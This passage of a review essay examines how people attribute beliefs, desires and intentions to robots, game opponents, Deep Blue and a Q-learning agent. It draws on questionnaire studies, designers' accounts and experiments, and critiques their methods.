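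In a further experiment, 55 visitors to a Chicago museum typed ten yes-or-no questions to what they thought was the operating system of the robot Asimo. The answers were unrelated to the questions. Some visitors got five yeses and five noes in random order, others got eight yeses, and the rest got eight noes. Visitors who got the even mix credited Asimo with more of a mind than the other two groups taken together. When compared with each group separately, they differed significantly only from those who mostly heard no (p = 0.015), and not from those who mostly heard yes (p = 0.33). If unpredictability alone were responsible, they should have differed from both.

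Two more experiments tested motivation more directly. People anthropomorphised more when they had an incentive to predict something's behaviour accurately, and anthropomorphising something made it seem more predictable and easier to understand. This helps to explain why people keep anthropomorphising machines even when it misleads them, because they can feel that they understand a machine better without predicting it any better. In *Belief as explanation*, which is about religious belief, Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025) also put motivation at the centre of a theory of agency and anthropomorphism.

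The findings on unpredictability appear to conflict with those on movement. Ueda and Fukuda's robot seemed more alive the less randomly it moved, and viewers rarely credit randomly drifting triangles with intentions. The difference may depend on whether the unpredictable actions look purposeful. An alarm clock that either runs away or pounces is hard to predict, but each action resembles something an animal would do on purpose, whereas a drifting triangle does nothing that a motive would help to explain. Waytz and colleagues similarly say that people will look for another kind of explanation if the thing does not suggest a humanlike one.

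### From hidden agents to visible machines

Barrett described two steps, in which people first detect an agent and then use their ordinary understanding of minds to give it beliefs and desires. Most of Maij and colleagues' experiments concern the first step, such as finding a walker among moving dots. Explaining what a robot vacuum cleaner is doing belongs to the second, because people already know it is there. Someone who is slow to see a walker in a noisy display might still be quick to decide that a vacuum cleaner is avoiding the kitchen. Maij and colleagues' experiment with geometrical figures is closer to the second step, and there too threat did not increase the attribution of intentions.

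The idea that over-attribution is the safer mistake also doesn't fully apply to machines. Someone who hears a rustle and wrongly imagines a predator usually comes to little harm, but a pedestrian who wrongly thinks that a driverless car has noticed them and means to stop could be killed. With machines, the safer mistake depends on the situation and on which purpose the person attributes. For example, it may be safer to suspect that a robot arm is about to swing than to trust it to wait.

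Bracanović (2026) nevertheless extends the theory to AI in *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*. On this view, robots and chatbots trigger an ancient tendency to detect agents too readily, and AI ethicists are no less susceptible than anyone else. Bracanović concedes that no concrete data support the claim about ethicists, and relies partly on how often they describe AI systems as having beliefs and intentions. As with the vending machine, this wording may be only a convenient way of speaking. Bracanović also assumes that current AI systems have no intentions or desires, which is one of the points in dispute.

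Andersen's account is easier to apply to visible machines, because Bayes' rule works for competing explanations of behaviour as well as for the presence or absence of an agent. The ambiguity then comes from the behaviour rather than from mist or noise. People who watch the heating controller while the doors are open can see every reading clearly, but the readings are equally likely whether it is regulating the living room or the hallway. If they began 90 per cent sure that it was regulating the living room, then by Bayes' rule they should still be 90 per cent sure after a month of watching.

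## Measuring whether people treat robots as having beliefs and desires

Theories about why people over-attribute intentions to robots assume that people do so. Testing this assumption requires measuring how readily people explain a robot's behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires. Most people say no when asked directly whether a robot has a mind, so many studies use less direct measures.

### Thirty-four scenes and a slider

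Marchesi and colleagues, at the Italian Institute of Technology in Genoa, developed the InStance questionnaire around a humanoid robot called iCub. The questionnaire has 34 scenes, each shown in a sequence of three photographs. iCub appears with one or more people in 13 of them. Below the photographs are two sentences with a slider between them. One sentence gives a mechanistic explanation of iCub's behaviour, such as a fault or a calibration routine, and the other gives a mentalistic explanation, such as a desire or curiosity. In one scene, the sentences are "iCub was unbalanced for a moment" and "iCub was trying to cheat by looking at opponent's cards".

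The slider runs from 0 (completely mechanistic) to 100 (completely mentalistic) and starts at 50. Participants move it towards the sentence they find more plausible. Each participant's overall score is the average across the 34 scenes.

The 106 Italian speakers who completed the questionnaire online had an average score of 40.73, on the mechanistic side. Averages for individual scenes ranged from 10.07 to 78.16. Nine of the 34 scenes averaged above 50, and eight of those nine included a person. The published scores average about 50 for the scenes with people and about 35 for the rest.

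An average near 50 can result from clear but conflicting opinions, which most people seem to have had about one scene that averaged 50.28 with a standard deviation of 41.7. The standard deviation would have been close to 0 if everyone had left the slider near the middle, and 50 if half had chosen each extreme.

Marchesi and colleagues found the same polarisation when they analysed all the answers from the 89 participants who were completely unfamiliar with robots. They suggest that people have many words for describing things with or without minds, but few for anything in between. The format may also have contributed, because a slider between two sentences could lead people to pick one.

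Of these 89 people, 62 scored below 50 overall and 27 (30 per cent) scored above 50. Those 27 averaged only 58, so even they must have favoured the mechanistic sentence in many scenes and did not consistently treat iCub as having a mind.

### What an average of 41 means

If people saw purposes in machines by default, we would expect an average above 50, especially for a robot with a face and hands. Marchesi and colleagues tested the average only against 0, the score of someone who chose the mechanistic extreme every time. That test is very easy to pass when the slider starts at 50. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the average was also clearly below the midpoint. This is evidence against a general tendency to prefer mentalistic explanations of robots.

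The midpoint of the scale is only the point where two particular sentences seem equally plausible, so a score's position relative to it does not show that people attribute too little to robots, or the right amount. If the alternative to saying that iCub was cheating had been that its left ankle was faulty, more people might have chosen cheating without thinking any differently about robots.

Before the main study, 14 philosophy graduates rated the sentences without the pictures, on a scale from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic). The mentalistic sentences averaged 8.2, as intended, but the mechanistic ones averaged 4.3, close to the middle. The researchers rewrote 15 of the sentence pairs, and they acknowledge that the ambiguity of the final sentences needs further study.

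There is also no correct score to compare with 41. The scenes are fictional, so there is no fact about whether iCub lost its balance or tried to cheat, and the researchers wanted the two explanations to be equally plausible. Someone who thinks that no robot ever wants anything would say the correct score is 0 and conclude that nearly everyone over-attributes. But someone who imagines that iCub is running a program designed to win at cards might think the mentalistic sentence describes that scene better.

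The questionnaire is more useful for comparisons, which is what Marchesi and colleagues designed it for. Researchers can change a robot's appearance or behaviour and see whether people's scores rise or fall from the baseline.

### A shorter version

Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, gave the 34 scenes to 353 French speakers to find which ones worked well together. They removed two scenes that participants had called confusing. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions people tend to answer alike, and kept 12 scenes, six with iCub interacting with people and six with iCub alone. The average score was 51 for the first set and 31 for the second. A new sample of 135 people produced almost the same averages, 49 and 28.

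Separate scores are an improvement because the original average depended on the mix of scenes. The first questionnaire had 13 scenes with people and 21 without. If those numbers had been swapped, the same pattern of answers would have produced an average of about 44 instead of 41.

Spatola and colleagues suggest that interactions are more complicated than solitary actions, and that people attribute intentions to simplify them. The people in the photographs may also give the robot an apparent purpose. Anyone sitting at a card game is presumably there to win, so viewers may see iCub as a player without thinking much about the robot itself.

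The researchers also checked whether people with higher scores saw more agency in robots on a separate questionnaire. When both measures concerned iCub, the correlations were 0.39 for the scenes with people and 0.41 for the scenes without. When the second sample rated the agency of NAO or Pepper instead, the correlations fell to 0.22 and 0.08. The test may therefore measure people's view of iCub more than a general tendency to see intentions in robots.

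Another of the checks is less convincing, because Spatola and colleagues would have counted either result as support for the test. They had argued that people who enjoy difficult thinking should give fewer mentalistic answers, because they would work out a more accurate mechanistic explanation. These people instead gave slightly more mentalistic answers (correlations of 0.22 and 0.26), and the researchers counted this as support too, reasoning that such people want to feel in control of their surroundings.

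The new version kept the photographs and the slider. Spatola and colleagues acknowledge that they only assumed mechanistic and mentalistic explanations are opposites. They also point out that some sentences mix intention with morality. For example, cheating is both deliberate and wrong, and people may react to either.

### Letting people use their own words

A chess player can say that the computer made a move because it wanted to protect its queen and also because its program gave that move the highest value. Someone who accepts both explanations has to leave the slider at 50, and so does someone who rejects both.

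The wording of the answer options also affects the results. In *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, Thellman and Ziemke (2019) describe experiments by Fiala and colleagues in which people could say either that a robot "knew" the location of a box or that it had "identified" it. Given that choice, people preferred not to attribute mental states. So when a questionnaire offers only "knew", some people may agree with it because they have no better way to say that the robot found the box.

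Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people to explain a robot's behaviour in their own words and sorting the explanations into categories. Suppose a robot goes into the kitchen and someone asks why. "Because it wanted to get a cup" gives a reason and mentions a desire. "To get a cup" gives the same reason without a mental word, and "because its timer went off" gives a cause. A researcher who only counted words like "want" and "think" would miss the purpose in the second answer.

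de Graaf and Malle (2019), in *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences*, applied this approach to robots. They found that people explain a robot's behaviour with the same basic kinds of explanation that they use for human behaviour. This is good evidence that mentalistic explanations are not just a product of the sentences that researchers write.

When people explain a robot's action by its purpose, such as "to get a cup", this is limited evidence that they think the robot has beliefs and desires. They could be describing what its designers built it to do, just as one might say that a valve opens to release steam. Asking why the robot did something may also encourage people to give reasons, because that question normally calls for reasons when it is asked about humans.

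### Comparing robots with humans and dogs

InStance scores would be easier to interpret if we knew how people would score a human in the same scenes. Marchesi and colleagues tried this, but participants found the task very strange and said the person seemed robotic. The person had to match iCub's posture and lack of expression, and explanations such as "calibration of motors" make little sense for a human. A machine without human features would not work as a comparison either, because many of the mentalistic sentences refer to things like the direction of iCub's gaze.

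Marchesi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that avoided mechanistic sentences. Participants saw pictures and descriptions of a person or a humanoid robot doing the same thing, such as burning a cake, and rated how intentional the action was. The ratings for the person and the robot were very similar, though participants were less confident about the robot.

Other researchers ask people to rate a robot's mental abilities. In *Development and validation of the Attribution of Mental States Questionnaire (AMS-Q)*, Miraglia, Peretti and colleagues (2023) showed 271 Italian adults silhouettes of a human, a dog and a robot. Participants rated each one on 24 abilities, from 1 ("No, not at all") to 5 ("Yes, very much").

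| Type of ability | Human | Dog | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or positive mental states, such as thinking, wanting and loving | 4.32 | 3.70 | 2.02 |
| Negative mental states, such as fear, and deception | 4.27 | 3.09 | 1.60 |
| Senses | 4.22 | 4.54 | 2.53 |

Participants rated the dog's senses higher than the human's, so they were not just rating how human each silhouette looked. They attributed much less of a mind to the robot than to the dog or the human.

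But these averages don't show whether people think robots have intentions. The first row combines 13 abilities, including intending and wanting but also dreaming, loving and having fun. Someone who gave the robot 4 for learning, remembering, making decisions and having intentions, and 1 for the other nine, would average 1.9. The questions are also about what a robot can do in general, and a person who thinks robots can have intentions may still explain a particular movement by a loose wire.

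Researchers who have studied mental abilities separately disagree about which ones people attribute to robots. Thellman and Ziemke cite a 2007 study in which people credited robots with abilities such as memory and planning, but not with experiences such as fear and pain. In a later study, people were reluctant to say that a robot felt pain or anger but more willing to say that it saw red or smelled a banana. In another, people's answers depended on what they had read about the robot's function.

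In *Mental State Attribution to Robots*, Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke (2022) reviewed 155 empirical studies and found that people tend to attribute more mental states to robots than to computers, and most to humans. The size of these differences seems to depend on whether the machine interacts socially. People's age and motivation also affect their attributions, as do the robot's behaviour, appearance and identity.

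This ranking is sensible, since humans certainly have minds, but it doesn't show whether people over-attribute minds to robots. People could put computers, robots and humans in the right order while crediting robots with too much mind, too little or about the right amount.

### Sitting opposite the robot

Photographs don't show the timing of a robot's movements or its reactions to people, both of which have strong effects in experiments with moving shapes and robots. InStance participants have to imagine what happened between pictures, and the researchers digitally edited the pictures in ten of the scenes.

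Abubshait and Wykowska (2020), in *Repetitive Robot Behavior Impacts Perception of Intentionality and Gaze-Related Attentional Orienting*, combined the questionnaire with a live encounter. Participants sat facing the robot iCub, which had a screen on either side. The robot looked at them and then turned to one of the screens. Half a second later, a letter appeared on one of the screens, and participants pressed a key to identify it. The robot looked at the correct screen only half the time, so its gaze did not predict where the letter would appear.

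People usually respond faster when a letter appears where a face has just looked, and the size of this advantage is called the gaze-cueing effect. Earlier experiments found a larger effect when people thought the gaze came from an intentional agent rather than a pre-programmed machine, so the effect might indirectly measure whether people see a robot as an intentional agent.

Participants completed 96, 176 or 256 trials. They answered half of the InStance questions beforehand and the other half afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 10. Scores rose by 0.57 after 96 trials and 0.58 after 176, but by only 0.08 after 256. The gaze-cueing effect instead grew with the number of trials, from 8 milliseconds to 13 and then 15. We would expect the two to change together if both were good measures of whether people saw iCub as intentional.

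Abubshait and Wykowska suggest that people lost interest in explaining the robot once its behaviour became repetitive. This fits the theory that people attribute human motives to things partly because they want to understand them. However, a COVID-19 lockdown stopped the experiment after 27 of the planned 63 participants, and the analysis included only 26, about nine per group. Questionnaire scores changed by different amounts in the short and long sessions, but the difference is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The difference in gaze-cueing is also uncertain. In addition, people follow a gaze partly by reflex, even when they know it will mislead them, so they can follow iCub's gaze without attributing any intention to it.

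The 2022 review of 155 studies also found conflicts between studies that rely on what people report and studies that record their behaviour or brain activity.

### Talking about a robot's mind and believing in it

Datteri's distinction between using mental language and believing that the mental states exist also applies to the slider. Someone who moves it to 90 for the sentence about cheating at cards may believe that iCub really wants to win, or may only be using "cheat" as shorthand for where the program pointed the camera, and the score is the same in both cases.

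Thellman and Ziemke cite evidence from 2008 that what people say about robots sometimes differs from what they believe. People may describe a robot's behaviour in mental terms and then, when asked directly, deny that it has a mind. They may never have believed that it had one, or they may have given the answer they thought was respectable.

Datteri later collaborated on a survey that measured the beliefs themselves. In *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026) asked 66 Swedish-speaking adults to choose one of three positions, first about today's robots and then about robots in principle, including future ones.

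| Do robots have thoughts and intentions? | Today's robots (%) | Robots in principle (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 4.5 | 18.2 |
| Don't know | 24.2 | 30.3 |
| No | 71.2 | 51.5 |

Only three people thought that today's robots have thoughts and intentions. Almost a quarter said they did not know, an answer that a yes-or-no question would not have allowed. Those who said no often explained that robots only follow programs or lack a biological basis for thought. Some of them accepted that robots could simulate thinking.

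The wording may have made it easier to answer "no". Participants who answered "no" chose the statement that today's robots "lack genuine thoughts and intentions", but the "yes" statement did not include the word "genuine". Someone who thinks that robots have intentions of a simple, mechanical kind could have agreed with both statements.

Thellman and colleagues also wanted to know whether these were settled beliefs or assumptions people had adopted for convenience. They had participants consider 15 statements about thinking, such as "Insects can think", and then asked them again about robots in principle. Sixty of the 66 participants gave the same answer as before. The researchers think this points to belief, because people revise convenient assumptions more easily, but they note that the exercise was short. Participants may also have wanted to be consistent with what they had said a few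 minutes earlier.

By comparison, 30 per cent of the InStance participants who were unfamiliar with robots favoured mentalistic sentences overall, and many others chose them for particular scenes. The gap between 4.5 and 30 per cent is only weak evidence that people use mental language more often than they believe in robot minds, because the two figures come from different people answering different questions in different countries. A better study would have the same people explain a robot's behaviour and then say whether the robot really has the beliefs and desires they mentioned.

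People who say that iCub is cheating, but don't believe that it wants anything, could still be over-attributing if thinking of it as cheating leads them to expect it to do things it will not do.

### Scoring predictions

Thellman and Ziemke (2019) argue that researchers should measure people's predictions of robot behavior. They separate four questions that studies often confuse: whether robots have minds, whether people think they do, which mental states people attribute to them, and whether attributing those states helps people predict what the robots will do. Hardly anyone had studied the last question at the time.

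Some researchers propose using false-belief tasks, which psychologists developed to test whether children understand that other people can be mistaken. In a version with a robot, a participant might see someone put a ball in a red box while the robot is in the room. The robot leaves, and someone moves the ball to a blue box. The participant then predicts which box the robot will go to when it returns for the ball.

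A participant who considers what the robot has seen will say the red box, and one who considers only where the ball is will say the blue box. If nobody had moved the ball, both would give the same answer, so the test would not distinguish between them. Unlike the scenes in the InStance questionnaire, this task has a correct answer, because the robot goes to one box or the other.

The correct answer depends on how the robot works. If it receives pictures from a camera on the ceiling, it will go straight to the blue box. A participant who assumed it could see only through its own eyes will be wrong. That participant has made a definite mistake by treating the robot too much like a person, and a slider between two sentences could not have revealed it.

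A correct prediction doesn't show how the participant arrived at it. One person may choose the red box by reasoning that the robot believes the ball is there, and another by reasoning that the robot's memory still contains the old coordinates. As with Dennett's chess computer, both descriptions lead to the same prediction.

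## What players read into video-game opponents

Game designers write the rules behind each opponent, so they can compare what players say about a character with what its program does. Players act on their guesses about an opponent and soon find out whether they were right. However, designers deliberately make simple characters look purposeful, so game characters are not a representative sample of machines.

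### A guard with three states

Many game characters run on a finite-state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state only when a particular trigger occurs. A simple guard might have three states.

| Current state | Trigger | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol: walk a fixed route | The player comes into view | Attack |
| Attack: shoot at the player | The player is out of view for ten seconds | Patrol |
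| Attack: shoot at the player | Health falls below 25 | Flee |
| Flee: run to the nearest medical kit | Health rises above 60 | Patrol |

Suppose the guard starts with 100 points of health and each hit removes 20. After three hits it has 40 points and is still shooting. The fourth hit leaves it with 20, and it runs away. A player might say the guard fought bravely and then lost its nerve, and could use this description to predict that the next guard will also run when badly hurt.

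The description fails in other situations. If the player runs out of ammunition, a frightened person who noticed might turn round and fight, but the guard keeps running because none of its triggers involves the player's gun. Once the guard has recovered, it goes back to its usual route, even if the player expects it to seek revenge.

### Tougher enemies in *Halo*

In their 2002 talk *The Illusion of Intelligence*, Butcher and Griesemer described how the studio Bungie designed the alien enemies in its shooting game *Halo*. Bungie usually invited 25 to 35 people who had never played the game and were not keen gamers, let them play for an hour, and then surveyed them. The talk included results from one test with weak enemies and another with tough ones.

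| Players' answers | Weak enemies (%) | Tough enemies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Very intelligent | 8 | 43 |
| Somewhat intelligent | 72 | 57 |
| Not intelligent | 20 | 0 |
| Too easy | 36 | 0 |
| About right | 52 | 92 |
| Too hard | 12 | 7 |

The slide with these figures doesn't give the number of players or specify what Bungie changed between the tests. Its headings include "Lifespan" and "Tougher = Smarter", which suggests that the tough enemies took longer to kill. The percentages for the weak enemies fit a panel of 25 players, in which case only two called them very intelligent, compared with about 12 of 28 for the tough ones. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance.

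A lecture at the University of Denver uses the same figures to teach that players perceive stronger enemies as smarter. If Bungie changed only how long the enemies survived, many players mistook extra health for extra intelligence. But an enemy that survives longer also has time to do more. One that dies after two seconds may fire a single shot, while one that lasts ten seconds can dodge, take cover and throw a grenade, even if both follow the same rules. Players may have rated the tough enemies as smarter because they saw more of what the program could do. Showing people equally long recordings of both kinds of enemy would help separate these explanations.

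### What *Halo*'s players missed

The same talk also described players who missed behavior the designers wanted them to notice. In *Halo*, small aliens called Grunts run away when their leader, an Elite, dies. At first no player noticed the connection. The designers kept making it more obvious until every Grunt fled every time, waving its arms and screaming, and half the time one of them shouted "Leader Dead, Run Away!" Even then, the designers estimated that fewer than a third of players understood why the Grunts were running. They had not measured this, but they had watched many people play.

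Players also misread a deliberate pause. In early versions, the enemies hesitated briefly between seeing the player and recognising them as an enemy, so that the player could shoot first or retreat. Players thought this was a fault, or in Dennett's terms a breakdown, and said it made the enemies look stupid, so Bungie removed it.

Yet players readily assumed that enemies standing near an important power switch knew they were supposed to protect it, although the designers said they had mostly faked such strategic goals. This may be because a guard beside a switch is a familiar sight with an obvious purpose, whereas a player has to connect two events in the middle of a fight to see why the Grunts are fleeing.

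Some of what players read into these enemies was correct. In a talk reported by Kumar (2008) in *In-Depth*, Bungie's Damian Isla explained that each enemy has its own record of where the player is, which can be wrong. If the player creeps away unseen, the enemy acts as if the player were still at the last recorded position. A player who says "it thinks I'm behind the crate" will therefore predict its behaviour correctly. The enemy is like the character in the false-belief task who looks for the ball in the wrong box.

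### Shouts that sound like teamwork

In the 1998 shooting game *Half-Life*, hostile marines yell things like "cover me!" as they attack. Khoo, Dunham and colleagues report in *Efficient, Realistic NPC Control Systems using Behavior-Based Techniques* that players often described the marines' skilful teamwork, although each marine acted independently and the program chose the shouts at random. They offer this as a well-known anecdote, so we can't tell from it how many players made the mistake.

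Khoo and colleagues argued that designers should take advantage of this tendency instead of building elaborate reasoning into their characters. They wrote a *Half-Life* opponent called Groo, which flees if it needs to, otherwise collects useful items, and otherwise fights. At every update, the program checks these behaviours in order of priority and moves Groo according to the first one whose conditions apply.

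Suppose Groo has only a poor weapon and a better one is in sight. It goes to pick it up, and at a later update a fighting behaviour takes over. A player might think Groo had planned to arm itself and come back, but the program never represented the return to the fight. Khoo and colleagues say of the same list that Groo's "sense of self-preservation overrules his killer instinct". They had written the rules, so they clearly chose this description for convenience and were not mistaken about how Groo works.

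Experienced players who tried the opponents mostly agreed that they did things a human player would do. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is also anecdotal. They cite a case study by Laird and Duchi which suggests that reaction time and aim strongly affect how human an opponent seems. Neither requires the opponent to have a complicated plan.

### Real and apparent tactics in *F.E.A.R.*

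The soldiers in the 2005 shooting game *F.E.A.R.* do make plans, which makes it harder to say what players got wrong. In *Three States and a Plan*, Orkin (2006) explains that the soldiers' finite-state machine has only three states, which do little more than move a soldier around and play animations. A separate planning program determines where the soldier goes and what it does there.

Each soldier has a set of goals, such as killing an enemy or reaching cover, and a set of actions. Every action has preconditions, effects and a numerical weight. Attacking, for example, requires a loaded gun, and reloading produces one, so if the gun is empty, the program plans a reload before the attack. When several sequences of actions would achieve the goal, it chooses the one with the lowest total weight. It can also plan again after a failure. If a player holds a door shut, the soldier tries to open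 it, then kicks it, and finally dives through a window. A player who says that the soldier is trying to get in is right, and could predict that it will look for another route.

The soldiers' group behavior is simpler. A squad program can give nearby soldiers one of four basic sets of orders, such as having one soldier fire while the others move to cover. Players thought they also saw more advanced tactics, but Orkin wrote that "we actually did not have any complex squad behaviors at all".

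| What the player sees | What the program does |
|---|---|
| One soldier fires while the others run for cover | The squad program gives them these separate jobs |
| A soldier circles round to attack from the side | It sends the soldier to the only available cover, and a wall forces the soldier to take a back route |
| Soldiers close in from both sides | It sends each soldier to nearer cover, which happens to be on either side of the player |
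| The last survivor calls for reinforcements, and more soldiers appear | It plays a recorded line, and the player would have met more soldiers anyway |

A player who thinks the soldiers like to attack from the side has attributed the wrong goal to them. If the nearest cover is straight ahead, this player may watch the side door while the soldiers come up the middle.

The recorded dialogue encourages such mistakes. One player wrote admiringly on a forum that the soldiers gave each other orders and then carried them out. This was partly right, because the squad program did send orders. But the soldiers did not respond to each other's words, because the program chose the dialogue after deciding what they would do. A soldier who stayed put under fire could shout "I've got nowhere to go!", which made the lack of movement look like a considered decision. Orkin summarised the studio's approach as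 "If the AI didn't say it, it didn't happen". He writes in *Combat Dialogue in FEAR* that reviewers and forum users noticed the coordinated squads most.

### What makes an opponent seem intelligent

Designers' stories show what players can misread, but experiments are better for finding out why. Poivet, Pelachaud and Auvray (2025), in *Breaking players' expectations*, showed 102 players four silent videos from a military shooting game, in which a soldier or a civilian either attacked the main character or surrendered. Players rated the characters as more intelligent when their behaviour matched their clothes, with soldiers attacking and civilians surrendering. This match accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in ratings of intelligence and 11 per cent in ratings of how sensible the characters were.

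Whether the character attacked or surrendered accounted for about 13 per cent of the variation in ratings of its competence, compared with 2 per cent for whether its behaviour matched its clothes. (The paper presents the first figure as an interaction between clothes and match, which in this design is the same as comparing attack with surrender.) The researchers had earlier found that players rate more aggressive characters as more capable. This fits the *Halo* playtests, in which tougher enemies seemed smarter.

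In a second experiment, people played two sessions of the game and then watched the same videos. One group met only attacking soldiers and surrendering civilians, and a second met only surrendering soldiers and attacking civilians. In a third group's game, both soldiers and civilians could attack or surrender. Players said whether they would shoot at a character based on its appearance and how certain they were. After both sessions, the first two groups were more certain than the third, in whose game clothes did not reliably predict behaviour. Players' confidence therefore followed the evidence, at least for a simple pattern they could check repeatedly. The volunteers came through the games company Ubisoft, and 91 of the 102 in the first experiment were men, so other players might respond differently.

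Two experiments compared hand-written opponents with trained ones. In *Motivating Physical Activity via Competitive Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), people played ten rounds of a physical game against a robot using a policy trained by reinforcement learning and ten against one using a strong hand-written policy. Seventy per cent considered the learned policy more intelligent, and described it as "defensive" and "diverse". They had some reason to think it more intelligent, because they got lower scores against it, averaging 349 points compared with 384 against the hand-written policy. It was also better at stopping them from improving with practice.

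*Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026) compared three opponents in a team combat game. The first used a behaviour tree, a hand-written structure of conditions and actions. The second was a reinforcement-learning agent, and the third combined reinforcement learning with a language model that made the plans. Fifteen people played against all three and chose the one they found most humanlike.

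| Opponent | People who called it the most humanlike (of 15) | Wins against human teams (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with language-model planning | 9 | 23 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 5 | 1 |
| Behaviour tree | 1 | 12 |

The agent trained by reinforcement learning alone won only once, while the behaviour tree won 12 times, but more players found the agent humanlike. It also tied for the highest challenge rating. So opponents do not have to win often to impress players, although 15 players are too few to rank the three opponents reliably. Players said an opponent seemed human when it adapted to them or did several things at once. One player mentioned that an opponent collected health items when its health was low, which the guard with three states also does.

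These ratings don't show whether players knew what an opponent was trying to achieve. Researchers have tested that separately, for example by asking people which goal an agent playing *Ms. Pacman* was trained to pursue.

### Believing that the opponent is a machine

What players are told about an opponent can matter as much as what it does. *Game AI Not Fun?* (Ito, 2026) combined nine studies and found that people enjoyed playing against a computer less than playing against a human (g = 0.63, a medium to large difference). In six of the nine, the experimenters deceived players about who or what controlled the opponent, so real differences in how humans and computers play are unlikely to explain the whole result. Ito's wider review of 20 studies includes some in which players knew the computer moved at random, followed a fixed rule or learned from them. But it covers enjoyment and motivation,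 not how much purpose players saw in each kind of opponent.

People can also overlook a human player's purposes if they think they are watching a machine. For *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (2017), researchers showed people a recorded match between two professional players of the strategy game *StarCraft II* and told them that one player was an AI. Most believed it. One participant explained a habit of the supposed AI by saying "he must have been programmed to spam". Another noticed that it sometimes behaved like a human, which was good evidence that the player was human, but explained this away by suggesting that the AI was trying to act like one.

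*Navigates Like Me* (2023) suggests why such evidence is easy to explain away. Judges trying to tell human players from AI ones by how they moved through a game looked for similar traits, such as smooth movement and a clear goal. But their beliefs about AI may have affected whether they associated those traits with humans or machines. A judge who thinks machines are efficient could take a direct route as a sign of AI, while one who thinks machines wander aimlessly could take it as a sign of a human.

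### Kasparov and Deep Blue

In May 1997, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov lost a six-game match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. There is good support for the claim that a bug made the computer play a random move. A popular story adds that Kasparov mistook the move for deep strategy and that the shock cost him the match, but these claims lack good support.

The move came near the end of the first game, which Kasparov was winning. On its 44th move, Deep Blue moved a rook to a square where the piece did no good, and the computer lost the game a move later. In *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, a chess forum contributor called BB+ quotes Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the computer's designers. Hsu wrote that the program was going to play a different rook move, which would have prolonged the game, but a bug made it play the losing one. A related machine had lost a pawn in a training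 match because of the same bug.

Murray Campbell, another of the designers, also blamed a bug when the writer Nate Silver interviewed him for a book published in 2012. In the version reported in NBC News' *Glitch may have helped supercomputer beat chess champ in historic match*, the program was unable to choose a move and picked one at random. Hsu's account suggests instead that the program had already chosen a better move.

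Kasparov's own interpretation of the move is less certain. The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a series from the University of Houston, says that he studied the move with his own chess computer and decided that Deep Blue was luring him into a long, losing sequence. If so, he assumed that the machine was working properly, which is the mistake Dennett warned about when he called the intentional stance risky. Silver argues that the move badly shook Kasparov's confidence, but NBC News says only that it may have. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* describes the idea that the bug won Deep Blue the match as speculation. Kasparov lost the second game but drew the next three before losing the last.

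Some versions, including Finley's in Wired and one in TIME, wrongly link the bug to the move that made Kasparov suspect IBM of cheating. That move came in the second game, when Deep Blue could have won material with its queen but instead played a quiet bishop move that prevented a counterattack. Kasparov and many others thought this was too sophisticated for a computer and suspected that a human had intervened. Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014) quotes Kasparov's later comment that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger".

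A computer can play such a move without a sense of danger if it searches far enough ahead to find the counterattack and scores the resulting positions low. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) attribute Deep Blue's success partly to its extensive search and its complex method of scoring positions. If the reports are right, Kasparov mistook a bug for strategy in the first game, and a day later suspected human involvement in a move that the computer could have found by calculation.

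Kasparov resigned the second game shortly after Deep Blue moved its king to the wrong square. Analysts soon decided that this mistake would have allowed him to draw. A player who believed the machine had foreseen everything would have had little reason to look for such a mistake, but we do not know whether this is why Kasparov missed it.

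## What people believe about learning agents after watching them

Unlike most game opponents, a reinforcement-learning agent changes as it trains, so people who watch it may form beliefs about how it learns as well as what it wants. For the simplest agents, the whole learning procedure can be written in one line, so we can compare it with how viewers say the agent learns.

### One stored number per situation and action

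A tabular Q-learning agent keeps a table with one number for every action in every situation. On a grid of 8 by 8 squares with four possible moves, that makes 64 × 4 = 256 numbers. Each number, written Q(s, a), estimates how much reward the agent will collect from then on if it takes action a in situation s. After each move, the agent changes one number:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

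Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is its new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest number in the table for s′. The setting α controls how far the number moves with each update, and γ, which is usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. The agent moves right from a square where the number for "right" is 0.5. It receives no reward, and the highest number for the new square is 0.8. The new estimate is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is 0.22 above the old one, so the stored number rises by a tenth of that, from 0.5 to 0.522. The other 255 numbers stay the same. During training the agent sometimes moves at random, which lets it try new actions. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest number for its current square.

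FrozenLake is a common practice task for learning agents, in which a character has to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. Under the standard rules, reaching the goal earns 1 point and everything else earns 0. Falling into a hole just ends the attempt.

Suppose every number starts at 0 and the character never slips. The first time it falls into a hole, the update is 0 + 0.1 × [0 + 0 − 0] = 0, so the table doesn't change and the agent is just as likely to step into the same hole next time. When it first reaches the goal, the number for its last move rises to 0.1. If it later returns to the square where it made that move, the number for the move that brought it there rises to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. Moves farther from the goal gradually get higher numbers too, and the agent ends up avoiding holes because other moves have higher numbers.

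### What nine viewers said

Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (2025), in *Can you see how I learn?*, showed nine people videos of a tabular Q-learning agent learning FrozenLake. Five were students with some experience of reinforcement learning. The viewers could not intervene, but they imagined they were teaching the agent and said aloud what they thought was happening. The researchers divided the recordings into 264 statements and found four common themes, which covered 127 of the statements.

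| Theme | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | 23 | "The agent wants to explore and understand the environment that it is in" |
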